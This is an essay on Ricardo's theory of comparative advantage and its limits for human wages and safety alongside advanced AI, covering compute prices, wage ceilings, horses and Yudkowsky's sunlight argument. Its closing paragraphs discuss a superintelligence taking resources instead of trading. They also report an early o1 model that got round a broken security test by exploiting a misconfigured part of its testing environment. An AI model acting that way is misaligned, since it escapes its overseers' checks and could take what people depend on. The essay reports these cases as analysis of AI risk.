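# Comparative advantage between humans and AI, and its limits when one side can take instead of trade

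## Comparative advantage and what the theorem assumes

Comparative advantage is the economic result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one makes everything with less effort, provided that they differ in what they are relatively good at. The classic example comes from *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of David Ricardo's 1817 book on political economy. Economists regard the result highly. Morales Meoqui (2023) recounts that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam once challenged the economist Paul Samuelson to name one proposition in the social sciences that was both true and non-trivial. Some thirty years later, comparative advantage was the only one Samuelson could think of.

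Some people now use the theorem to argue that humans will still find paid work when AI does every job better. Others use it to argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, would do better to trade with people than to harm them. How strongly the theorem supports either argument depends on its assumptions.

### Ricardo's example

In the textbook version of the example, England needs 100 hours of labour to produce a unit of cloth and 120 to produce a unit of wine. Portugal needs 90 hours for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal therefore has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it can produce each with fewer inputs than England needs.

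But trade depends on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by putting a resource to one use. The 100 hours England needs to make a unit of cloth could have produced 100/120, or about 0.83, units of wine, while the 90 hours Portugal needs could have produced 90/80, or 1.125, units of wine.

| | Hours per cloth | Hours per wine | Wine given up per cloth | Cloth given up per wine |
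|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 1.125 | 0.89 |

England gives up less wine for each unit of cloth than Portugal does. This lower opportunity cost gives England the comparative advantage in cloth, and Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine. Neither country could have it in both goods, because the last column is the inverse of the one before it. Each country has a comparative advantage in one good unless their ratios are identical, in which case there is nothing to gain from trading.

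Suppose England sends Portugal one unit of cloth and gets back *t* units of wine, where *t* is the terms of trade, the rate at which one party's good exchanges for the other's. England spends 100 hours making the cloth and avoids spending 120*t* hours making the wine, so it saves 120*t* − 100 hours. Portugal spends 80*t* hours making the wine and avoids spending 90 hours making the cloth, so it saves 90 − 80*t* hours. England gains only if *t* is above about 0.83 and Portugal gains only if *t* is below 1.125, so both gain at any rate between those two numbers.

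| Wine paid for one cloth | England saves (hours) | Portugal saves (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0 | 23.3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 32 | 2 |
| 1.125 | 35 | 0 |

The middle row is the usual illustration. Without trade, England works 220 hours to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal works 170. If England makes two units of cloth (200 hours), Portugal makes two of wine (160 hours), and they swap one for one, each country still has one of each, and England saves 20 hours and Portugal 10. If they work the full hours instead, they produce 2.2 units of cloth and 2.125 of wine between them, up from two of each.

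The theorem applies to any two parties, not only countries. In a footnote, Ricardo imagines two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is a fifth faster at hats and a third faster at shoes. If the slower man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes in a week, the faster man can make 18 hats or 20 pairs. For each hat, the faster man gives up 1.11 pairs of shoes and the slower man gives up only one, so the slower man should make the hats. The arguments about AI descend from this footnote more than from Ricardo's wine and cloth example.

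Ricardo's figures are numbers of men working for a year, not hours per unit, and he didn't state how much cloth or wine they produced. Bernhofen and Brown (2018), in *On the Genius Behind David Ricardo's 1817 Formulation of Comparative Advantage*, trace the reading of them as labour per unit to James Mill in 1821. Ruffin (2002), in *David Ricardo's Discovery of Comparative Advantage*, takes the figures as the labour behind the two bundles that the countries swapped. England gives cloth that took 100 men a year to make and receives wine that would have taken it 120. On that reading, one bundle trades for the other by definition, and the savings that Piero Sraffa pointed out in 1930, a year's labour of 20 men for England and 10 for Portugal, follow by subtraction.

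Morales Meoqui goes further and argues that Ricardo wanted only to show that the labour in two goods does not determine their exchange value when they come from different countries, not to measure the gains from trade. He also denies that the figures make Portugal the more productive country, since Ricardo's labour counts include the work that went into tools, materials and buildings. This dispute over what Ricardo meant does not affect the modern theorem, which has its own proof.

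### What follows from the theorem, and what does not

If each party specialises in the good for which it has the lower opportunity cost, the two together can produce more than if each supplied itself. At least one way of dividing the extra output leaves both at least as well off as they would have been alone.

Ruffin gives the general form. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the hours that the home country needs for goods 1 and 2, let $a_1^*$ and $a_2^*$ be the hours that the foreign country needs, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the world prices. If home has the comparative advantage in good 1, then

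$$\frac{a_1}{a_2} \le \frac{p_1}{p_2} \le \frac{a_1^*}{a_2^*}.$$

With Ricardo's figures, the price of a unit of cloth lies between 0.83 and 1.125 units of wine, because workers make whichever good pays better. If cloth fetched only 0.7 units of wine, workers in both countries would earn more by making wine. Nobody would make cloth, and buyers who still wanted it would bid up its price until English workers went back to making it.

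The theorem does not determine where in that range the price ends up. John Stuart Mill addressed this in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) with an example in which ten yards of cloth take as much labour to make as 15 yards of linen in England and 20 in Germany. If the cloth trades for 15 yards of linen, Germany gets the whole gain, and if it trades for 20, England does. Between these limits, the rate depends on how much each side wants the other's goods. Suppose the rate starts at 17, and the Germans want more cloth at that rate than the English want linen to pay for. The Germans then have to offer 18. Mill's general rule is that the larger share of the gain goes to the country whose products foreigners want most and which wants little from abroad. If one side wants a fixed quantity and will take no more at any price, it can end up with practically the whole gain. Mill thought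 it would still leave the other side a little, to keep that side's own producers from coming back into the market.

The theorem also doesn't show that either party earns enough to live on. Ruffin derives a limit on wages to match the limit on prices. With Ricardo's figures, English pay must be between 67% and 90% of Portuguese pay. Above 90%, English cloth would cost more than Portuguese cloth, and below 67%, English wine would also be cheaper than Portuguese wine. So the less productive party does find something to sell, but it does so by accepting lower pay, and how much lower depends on how much less productive it is.

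If the English were a thousand times slower at both jobs, a unit of cloth would take them 100,000 hours and a unit of wine 120,000, but every opportunity cost would stay the same, and so would the range of terms at which both countries gain. An English worker who put in 2,000 hours a year could make a sixtieth of a unit of wine for himself, or get a fiftieth by making cloth and trading it one for one. Trade would make him 20% better off, just as in the original example, but he might well be starving. Even the best rate that Portugal could accept would bring him only 0.0225 of a unit. Ruffin writes that every country has a place in world markets however poor its circumstances of production, provided that its real income is "one on which people can survive". Textbook statements of the theorem tend to omit this proviso.

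### The textbook assumptions

The standard Ricardian model, as described in *Ricardian Model Assumptions*, a section of a trade textbook, has two countries making two goods with one input, labour. It also assumes that markets are perfectly competitive, the goods are the same wherever they come from, and shipping costs nothing. Labour moves freely between industries but not between countries, and everyone who wants work has it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ricardian Model* (2016) adds constant returns to scale, so the thousandth unit takes as many hours to make as the first.

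Several of these assumptions are there for convenience, and economists know roughly what happens without them. Shipping costs narrow the scope for trade. If bringing the wine home took more than 20 hours of labor per unit, England would be worse off swapping one for one than making its own. Mill observed that this is why most countries make many bulky goods themselves. Deardorff (2005) finds in *How Robust is Comparative Advantage?* that with more goods and countries, the strong results of the two-good model carry over in certain circumstances, but only weaker ones hold under more general assumptions.

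Ricardo's model treats all the workers in a country as alike, so it cannot represent a weaver who loses from trade while a vintner gains. MIT OpenCourseWare accordingly notes that it cannot deal with the distributional effects of trade. Suranovic's *International Trade Theory and Policy* adds that everyone could benefit in Ricardo's model, whereas most models of trade have losers as well as winners. Even if England gains from trade, some English people may lose, and the same would be true of humanity trading with AI.

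The assumption Ricardo himself cared about was that labour is immobile. He wrote that if capital and labour could move, England's capitalists and consumers in both countries would benefit from making both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. Ruffin counts 973 words in Ricardo's explanation of comparative advantage, 485 of them about the immobility of the factors of production. Ruffin denies Robert Torrens, a rival claimant, credit for the discovery partly because Torrens left this assumption out.

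Immobility matters because England has a place in the trade only if English labour has to be used in England, where an hour of it is worth more in cloth than in wine. If every input could move to wherever it produced most, absolute advantage would decide where goods were made, as it does between Yorkshire and London. The core result can survive partial mobility. Ruffin cites later models in which it holds even though capital moves freely and only labour stays put.

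When applied to individuals, the assumption holds automatically for labour, because a person's labour cannot move into someone else's body. It does not hold for land, energy or machines, which can pass from a less productive user to a more productive one, by sale or by some other route.

### Two assumptions that usually go unsaid

Ricardo's model also assumes that each party has a fixed amount of labour, whatever that labour earns. The MIT lecture lists this assumption as an "aggregate endowment of labor". If English wages fell below the cost of food, the model would still have the English working the same hours the following year. The assumption is nearly harmless for England and Portugal in 1817, but not when the productivity gap is a factor of a thousand, or when the worker is a horse and somebody else decides whether to keep feeding it.

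The other unstated assumption is that each party owns itself and its goods and may decline to trade. The theorem compares trading with an outside option, which is what a party gets if it makes no deal. In Ricardo's model, the outside option is living on one's own production, so "both sides gain" means that both do better than they would if left alone. That comparison is the right one only if each party can choose to be left alone.

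The arithmetic depends on this assumption. Portugal cannot get English cloth for half a unit of wine because at that rate the English would keep their cloth and make their own wine. The lower limit of 0.83 exists only because the English can refuse to trade, and the upper limit of 1.125 only because the Portuguese can. Even the small share of the gains that Mill left to the losing side in his extreme case depends on that side being able to go back to making its own linen. If England could not refuse, there would be no lower limit, and the Portuguese could pay as little as they chose for English cloth, including nothing.

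Specialisation still raises joint output when one side can take instead of trade. A king of Portugal who had conquered England would still get the most cloth and wine by setting the English to weaving. This part of the theorem depends only on production, so it holds whether or not anyone consents. The theorem's other conclusion, that both parties end up better off, depends on the exchange being voluntary.

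### Two claims about AI

The employment claim is that people will keep paid work even if AI outperforms them at everything. A May 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics website, supports this claim with the example of a master weaver in Lancashire in the 1800s. The master is better than his apprentice at every part of the job, including winding yarn onto bobbins. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because every hour the master spends winding is an hour away from the loom. AI has limited computing capacity, just as the master has limited time, so by the essay's reasoning there should still be work left for people.

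This use of the theorem is correct, but it supports only the conclusion that human labour will fetch some price above zero. People can live on their wages only if that price also covers the food, land and energy they need to stay alive and able to work. The theorem leaves out this condition because it treats the supply of labour as fixed, whatever labour earns. The Econlib essay concedes part of this, granting that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the benefits are distributed and that the floor under human wages drops as computing gets cheaper.

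The safety claim is that a powerful AI would prefer trading with people to harming them. The essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this claim with numbers before rejecting it. A person can make a hamburger or a cat video for 10,000 joules of energy each. An AI can make a hamburger for 5 joules and a video for 20. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, both gain, as Ricardo's theorem predicts. The person uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 he would need to make the hamburgers himself, and the AI uses 10 joules instead of the 20 it would need to make the video.

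But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that went into that one. Trading with the person is better for the AI than ignoring him, and taking his energy is far better than either. The theorem doesn't cover taking, because it assumes two parties who each own their resources and can turn a deal down. The essay concludes that comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade if people already have guarantees that protect them, but adds no security if they have none. I think that is right, and it means that the claim that comparative advantage will keep people safe assumes the protection it was supposed to provide.

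Either claim could be true without the other. People might be secure in their persons and property and still find that nobody will pay them a living wage. Or their work might be valuable to an AI that had no need to pay for it.

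## What comparative advantage implies for human work and wages alongside AI

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day do every job better than any person, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work, much of it similar to what they do today. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that readers had taken this as a guarantee. He had claimed only that it was possible, provided that something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people.

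### Smith's argument from scarce compute

In place of the master weaver, Smith uses a venture capitalist called Marc, who types faster than his secretary but hires him anyway to free his own time for deals. Compute, the computing capacity AI runs on, is scarce in the same way as Marc's time. People don't need any compute to think or lift things. However much the world builds, the amount at any moment is finite, so somebody has to choose what to use it for. AI will go to the uses that pay most, which leaves the rest to people.

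In his example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and the human does nothing. Although the AI is five times as productive as the human at medicine, using the compute there produces $1,000 less than using it for engineering.

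The AI's output is worth twice as much in engineering as in medicine, so the human has the comparative advantage in medicine as long as she would produce less than $400 in an hour of engineering. Smith assumes that her other options are worth much less than medicine. He also expects her pay to rise as AI makes everyone richer. He writes that if income per person reached $10 million, rich people wouldn't hesitate to pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

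Séb Krier of Google DeepMind built an online tool that demonstrates the same logic. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, the tool shows that even if AIs were much better than people at everything, total output would be largest if people still did some of the work. Krier acknowledged that this does not ensure human flourishing.

### The ceiling on wages

Suppose that a unit of compute rents for *r* dollars and does *a* units of some job, while a person does *h* units in an hour for a wage of *w*. A unit of work then costs *r*/*a* from the AI and *w*/*h* from the person. If the two are perfect substitutes, meaning that buyers care only about how much work they get, nobody will hire the person unless

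$$w \le r \times \frac{h}{a}.$$

A person can earn at most the price of compute times the ratio of human to AI productivity, which is one fifth in Smith's example. When compute costs $2,000 a unit, this ceiling is $400, but the doctor can earn only $200 because that is all her appointment is worth to the patient. The ceiling limits her pay only once compute costs less than $1,000 a unit, because using AI as a doctor is then profitable too.

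| Price of a unit of compute | Net gain from using it as a doctor | Most the human doctor can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −$1,000 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $0 | $200 |
| $500 | $500 | $100 |
| $100 | $900 | $20 |
| $10 | $990 | $2 |

The price of compute depends on the least valuable job that still gets some of it. Suppose there are 100 engineering jobs worth $2,000 each, along with medical jobs worth $1,000 each, and every job takes one unit of compute. With only 50 units, engineering employers would bid the price up to $2,000. With 150 units, 50 are left over for medicine, and the price drops to $1,000, because that is all the last buyer will pay. If there is enough compute for all the engineering and medicine, and the next most valuable job is worth $10, the price drops to $10.

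The theorem still holds at that price. The doctor is no worse at her job, her comparative advantage is still in medicine, and a clinic that hires her for $1.90 still saves money. But she saves the clinic only a fifth of a unit of something that has become cheap. If clinics compete for her, they will bid her pay up to $2, the best rate they could accept, so she would earn only $2 even while getting the entire gain from the trade.

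*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to an optimistic essay by David Oks, warns that the same outcome could occur on a larger scale, with people keeping a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earning a fraction of today's wages. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, an essay written after a discussion with Krier, claims that comparative advantage stops mattering much once AI is sufficiently capable and cheap, but describes this as a thought experiment about the limit. Nobody knows how far down the table the real economy would go.

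A $2 fee is also less dire than it sounds if other prices fall. When an AI appointment costs $10, $2 buys a fifth of one, which is as much medical care as the doctor provided to earn it. A commenter on the reply to Oks suggests that the important question is whether wages fall faster than the prices of the goods people want. If AI can make something from compute alone, people can always buy at least as much of it as they could have made themselves. But they may be able to buy less of the things that need other inputs, such as land and energy. Smith warns that AI's owners might bid up the prices of those inputs beyond other people's reach. Human wages will hold up only if compute stays scarce relative to those inputs.

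### Whether compute will stay scarce

Many technologists told Smith that he didn't understand how cheap compute would become. He replied that comparative advantage would still matter however much compute there was. More AI makes society richer, he argued, and a richer society wants more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI for its less valuable tasks keeps rising without limit. He is right that comparative advantage would still apply, but this doesn't establish that compute will become more expensive. For that cost to keep rising, growing wealth must add valuable uses for compute faster than growing supply fills them.

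It may not. Marc's time is scarce because nobody can make another Marc, but anyone with a spare computer can run another copy of an AI. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) treats this as a basic difference between human and artificial workers. People with rare skills earn a premium because their number is fixed, but an AI's skills earn none because competitors can add copies until the price falls to the cost of running one more. Each copy needs chips and power, so a commenter on the reply to Oks overstates the point in claiming that endless copying drives the opportunity cost of AI to zero. The price could still end up far below what AI's best uses are worth.

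The blogger Steve Newman pressed Smith on this point by email in March 2024. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman argues that a planetary overlord who cared only about material wealth would put every spare resource into making more AIs. Compute is limited in the short run because energy can't instantly become chips, but in the long run the overlord could build more chip factories, and would gain more by building them than by employing people.

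Smith had appealed to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He reasoned that since energy prices haven't risen like that, something specific to compute must be holding back its production. Newman objected that the world would keep building factories anyway, and would build more of the previous generation if the newest became too expensive. Smith agreed. The historical record also supports Newman. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) cites estimates that the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, even though Rock's Law implies that factories became about a hundred times more expensive over the same years.

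Newman asked whether the overriding consideration in the long run would be to turn more energy into compute, and Smith said he didn't know and that it depended on the technology. They agreed that if some natural limit holds back the number of AIs, comparative advantage applies and people should have plenty of work, and that a legal limit, such as a cap on the energy that goes to data centres, would have the same effect. Without either limit, they agreed, a government could still share out the wealth, for instance by nationalising natural resources and paying everyone from the proceeds. If none of these safeguards exists, they thought a large part of the population could end up destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. Newman expects no serious natural limit. Their remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about chips and politics,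 and Smith accordingly now presents the 2026 version of his essay as a case for some kind of restriction on data centres.

Newman's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* raises other objections that would apply even if compute stayed expensive, the first of which concerns quality. The wage formula assumes that five hours of the human doctor's work are equivalent to one hour of the AI's. That may be true of typing, but it fails for surgery, because five mediocre operations can't replace one good one. A patient who needs one operation and can get a safe one from an AI for $10 won't choose a riskier human surgeon for $2, or even for free. The same applies to any job in which a worse worker spoils valuable materials.

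He also points out that explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. In Smith's example, the doctor saves a fifth of a unit of compute. If finding her, instructing her and checking her work uses more than that, no wage above zero makes her worth hiring. Making compute scarcer doesn't help, because it raises the value of the compute used to hire and supervise her along with the value of the compute she saves. Shipping costs can rule out trade between countries in the same way.

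One reader replied to Newman that busy AIs would be so expensive that people would accept lower quality and more trouble from human workers. That could be true of many jobs if compute is very scarce, but not of jobs in which the overhead exceeds the work saved.

Newman's remaining worry is that the jobs left to people might change faster than people can retrain. Smith shares this worry, and imagines medicine passing from humans to AI and then back to humans ten years later, after medical schools have withered.

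### What the formal models find

Restrepo's model gives the wage ceiling a more general form. He assumes that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn compute into every kind of useful work, and that the supply of compute grows without bound. For any task, the amount of work done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha},$$

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the compute assigned to the task, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human labour. A task with a high α is expensive to automate.

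Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and otherwise its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at a fixed level without holding anything else back. He proves that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

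This is compatible with Ricardo's theorem, in which the two sides specialise, because his example never required both countries to specialise fully. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its own costs set the price at which they exchange. AI corresponds to the large country. Restrepo explains why it would not stay specialised. Suppose that AI did half of the bottleneck tasks and people did the other half. As compute grew, the economy would have ever more of what the AI half produced and the same amount of what the human half produced, so at some point it would be worth moving compute into the human half as well.

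If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

$$Y = A\,(Q + H),$$

where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *H* is the amount of compute that would replace all human labour, and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. A worker earns *A* times the compute needed to replicate her, assuming she does whichever of her tasks is hardest for computers. This is the ceiling again, and competition brings her pay right up to it. The price of compute settles at *A*, so it neither climbs without limit, as Smith expects, nor drops to zero.

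Labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). If *H* is 100 and *Q* grows from 100 to 9,900, labour's share falls from 50% to 1%, although total wages stay at 100*A*. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher figure for the brain, eight billion people would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. This comparison concerns the very long run, as the estimate he uses for present computing capacity, 10²¹ operations a second, equals the capacity of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains.

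Wages need not fall when labor's share of income does. Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. They would produce as much as they did before AGI. In a competitive economy, moving them could not raise total output, so they must have been adding at least that much where they were, and competitive wages equal what workers add.

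This result has two limits. It covers workers as a group, so some of them can still lose badly. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also takes land or energy, the AI-free zone has to compete with the AI economy to buy them, and the proof no longer works for wages. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. His other reason is that wages and income from land would still rise in total, which is less reassuring for people who own no land.

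Wages could reach this end point gradually or suddenly. If compute is the bottleneck, AI takes over a worker's last task only when her wage has already reached the cost of replacing her, so her pay doesn't change suddenly. If compute is plentiful but no one yet knows how to automate the task, she earns a premium for being irreplaceable until someone works it out, and then her wage drops suddenly to the cost of the compute.

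Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find a similar sudden drop in wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In Smith's summary of their model, the number of tasks that only people can do falls steadily, but wages hold up because human labour still complements the machines. When machines take over the last such task, labour suddenly becomes a poor substitute for them, and wages collapse, though not to zero. If a few tasks always remain beyond AI's abilities, wages grow without limit instead. In the model, scarce land and energy also push wages down in the long run, while innovation pushes them up.

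Imas and colleagues show that wages can fall well before AI outperforms everyone. Their example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. The coordinators are poor at both but help teams work together. A firm needs both skills, and its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding score and average writing score, which penalises weakness in either. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5.

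The model then adds an AI that is about as capable as the average person working alone. Firms can run as many copies as they like at a cost of 1 each. All 14 people keep their jobs, because human teams still beat teams of AIs, but their pay falls.

| | Pay before AI | Pay with AI at the human average | Pay with AI better than everyone at both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders and writers | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 |
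| Coordinators | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 |

In the first step, the specialists lose 30% of their pay and the coordinators lose 46%. Firms made up of AIs expand output until the price falls to an AI's cost of production, and people lose the premium they earned when only they could do the work. When the AI becomes superhuman at both coordination and the tasks, the coordinators lose their jobs, while the specialists keep theirs in a small niche market. Imas and colleagues attribute this to comparative advantage, but they limit the claim to AI that has only just become superhuman and stress that none of these scenarios is a forecast.

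These employment results also depend on the lowest pay people will accept. In the runs above, a person who stays out of work gets the equivalent of 0.25. In another run, people won't work for less than 1, the cost of one AI copy. As AI coordination improves in that run, AI-only firms eventually undercut firms with human workers, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

In the model, a firm may pay someone who coordinates better than the AI more than a copy of the AI costs, even if the AI is better than her at every individual task, because she makes every copy around her more productive. Imas and colleagues see early signs of this pattern in the labour market. In the studies they collect, junior employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 7.7% to 19% and starting wages by 4.2%, while senior workers' jobs and pay have held steady or risen.

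### When AI is not a perfect substitute

All the results in which wages fall to the cost of compute assume that enough AI can replace a person completely. Maxwell Tabarrok rejects this assumption in *AGI will not make labor worthless*. He argues that engines replaced horses because the two were perfect substitutes, and that people and AIs are not. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital to become more productive, and that people own the AIs and will spend some of the proceeds on things other people make. He calls the argument plausible and supported by history but grants that it isn't a mathematical deduction.

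Whether extra compute raises wages depends on how it combines with labour in production. Suppose output is the square root of the product of compute and labour. Each then makes the other more productive, and quadrupling compute doubles the wage. Restrepo's long-run economy instead adds compute and labour together, so extra compute does not change the wage. Capital has historically raised wages because machines needed people to operate them. Whether it continues to do so depends on whether production with AI still requires people for something.

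Physical work is one candidate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model with physical tasks that cost much more to automate than cognitive ones. It finds that labour can keep a positive share of income however much compute there is, because people go on performing some of the physical tasks. The disagreement with Restrepo is about robots rather than economics, since he assumes that computers will eventually control machines well enough to do those tasks too.

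The other candidate is work that customers want because a human does it. Restrepo is sceptical. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew you perfectly and never got tired, or keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In his model, a preference for people only raises α, the compute needed to make up for the missing human. People may keep working in live performance and hospitality, but their wages stay below the cost of automating their jobs, because above that level it would be worth using AI.

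Restrepo's examples involve patients who want to get better, and enough extra quality could well persuade them to accept AI instead. These examples are less convincing for services in which the human is part of what the customer is buying. Someone who wants to watch a person run a race, or to be married by their own priest, won't accept any amount of compute as a substitute. For those services α is infinite, contrary to Restrepo's premise, and the price of compute doesn't cap the wage.

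Pay then depends on how much people spend on such services and how many workers compete to provide them. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people spent 1% of their income on human-only services, that 1% would equal today's entire economy. But if people soon had all the live music and human company they wanted, that share would shrink as they got richer, and everyone who had lost other work would compete for the remaining work.

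## When earnings do not cover the cost of staying alive

Ricardo's model treats the supply of labour as fixed, but real workers have to eat. Over time, a person's wages plus any income from property must at least equal the price of upkeep, meaning the food, land and energy that person needs to stay alive and able to work:

$$wL + rT \ge U.$$

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *L* the hours worked, *T* the land the person owns, *r* the rent per unit of land, and *U* the price of upkeep. Comparative advantage implies only that *w* is above zero. The condition can fail because wages fall, as they would if cheap compute lowered their ceiling, or because upkeep becomes more expensive.

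### Outbidding a tenant

Suppose a man's work is worth 20 a day, and he rents the land that feeds him for 12, which leaves him 8. Then AI companies looking for land for solar panels and data centres bid the rent on every suitable plot up to 30. His whole wage is now 10 less than the rent. He is as good at his job as before, and an employer would still gain by hiring him for anything under 20, but he can't live on that.

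His situation is very different if he owns land. The table shows what he has left each day after paying for his upkeep, counting the rent on his land as income.

| Share of the land he owns | Left over when rent is 12 | Left over when rent is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | −10 |
| One third | 12 | 0 |
| Half | 14 | 5 |
| All | 20 | 20 |

Someone who owns the whole plot can survive at any rent, because he can refuse the companies' offer and keep living off the land. Someone who owns only part of it needs a larger share as the rent rises, and at a rent of 300 he needs fourteen fifteenths of the plot to survive. His wage protected him at the lower rent, but at 300 he depends on owning land and being able to keep it. If a creditor, a tax collector or a stronger neighbour can make him give it up, he is in the same position as the tenant.

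The companies in this example haven't taken anything, because taking means acquiring another party's resources without its consent. The landlord consented and received the full market price, and the tenant never owned the land, so outbidding him didn't violate his rights. Lawful outbidding can therefore kill people who own too little, while taking threatens owners as well. The harm from outbidding is also easier to remedy. The landlord gains 18 a day from the higher rent and the tenant is short by 10, so a government could give the tenant 10 of that gain and leave the landlord 8 better off.

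### What happened to the horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whose output stopped covering the cost of their upkeep. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). By 1958 it had fallen 87%, to under 3.4 million, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. The number of horses in cities and mines fell even faster, from 3.45 million in 1910 to about 380,000 in 1925.

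Smith argues that horses lost a competition for scarce resources, mainly urban land for stables and the time people spent looking after them. He thinks food mattered less, because calories were getting cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that supports his point about time, which is that by 1944 the tractor was saving farmers 760 million hours a year in caring for animals. But growing feed also took a lot of land. Between 1880 and 1920, draft animals ate the output of more than a quarter of American cropland. Farmers used 93 million acres to feed them in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960, having switched the rest to food and fibre for people.

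Tractors replaced horses because they could do the same work for less, which lowered the value of a horse's work. A 1943 study from the American South, which Csorba cites, found that using a tractor instead of mules for certain operations cut operating costs per acre by up to half. Expensive feed did not drive the horses out. Olmstead and Rhode think the newly available land almost surely pushed crop prices down.

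Horses kept a comparative advantage in some jobs. In 1956, farmers still used them to pull light implements such as planters and cultivators, and horses pulled the machines on about 12% of the acreage sown with corn and cotton planters. But two thirds of the farms that worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days that year, which was too little work to cover the cost of a year's feed.

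A horse's owner decided whether to keep feeding it. The horse had no savings, because the owner had kept whatever it earned above its upkeep. It owned no pasture and could not look for another employer. Once it cost more than it earned, it lived only if the owner was willing to bear the loss, and he could also decide not to breed another.

Popular accounts of horses going to the "glue factory" exaggerate how many people killed, at least early on. In Csorba's figures, the number of horses and mules that federally inspected plants slaughtered for animal food in 1940 was only 6% of the number that disappeared from farms that year, though this rose to 49% in 1956. The population later recovered somewhat, and a survey at the start of 1999 counted 5.3 million horses and other equines. Few of them pull ploughs, so presumably most are alive because people enjoy keeping them.

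Unlike horses, people can own land, vote and turn down a job, so what happened to horses is a poor guide to what will happen to people in general. It does show how little comparative advantage helps a worker who has none of those protections.

### Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to superintelligence in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He co-founded MIRI, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He is answering people who want to build AI as fast as possible and say that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

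Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that share of its energy. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that the Sun's size is no more reason to expect a superintelligence to leave us sunlight than Arnault's wealth is to expect him to send us $77.

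Yudkowsky compares earning enough to buy the sunlight to raising $77 by selling Arnault a cookie. Arnault might get more than $77 worth of enjoyment from the cookie, but he won't pay $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere. The wage ceiling applies here too. If the AI could make whatever people offered it from a cent's worth of sunlight, it would pay at most a cent. People could still find something to sell, as the theorem implies, but the income wouldn't cover the $77. Yudkowsky says the arithmetic assumes that "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing".

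Trade fails here because sunlight, unlike English labour in Ricardo's example, can go to whoever uses it best. The AI could produce far more with the sunlight than people could, so it would lose by leaving it to them even if they handed over everything they produced.

So far the argument depends mostly on prices, and it applies to any buyer that can use the sunlight more productively than people can. Preferences matter at one point, because an AI that wanted songs written by humans, for example, could not get them more cheaply by writing them itself.

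The argument also assumes that the AI owns the sunlight, which puts humanity in the position of the tenant in the earlier example. If people owned the light that falls on Earth and could defend that right, they wouldn't need to earn $77, because the AI would have to make them an offer, which they could refuse. Whether they could defend it depends on power, which prices don't determine.

The remaining steps depend on what the AI wants. One is that at least one superintelligence would want all the energy it could get, instead of stopping after a few gigawatts. MIRI's essay acknowledges this assumption and defends it partly with a security test of an early version of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The program the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the testing system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print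 the answer. Yudkowsky thinks training AIs on hard problems makes them this persistent.

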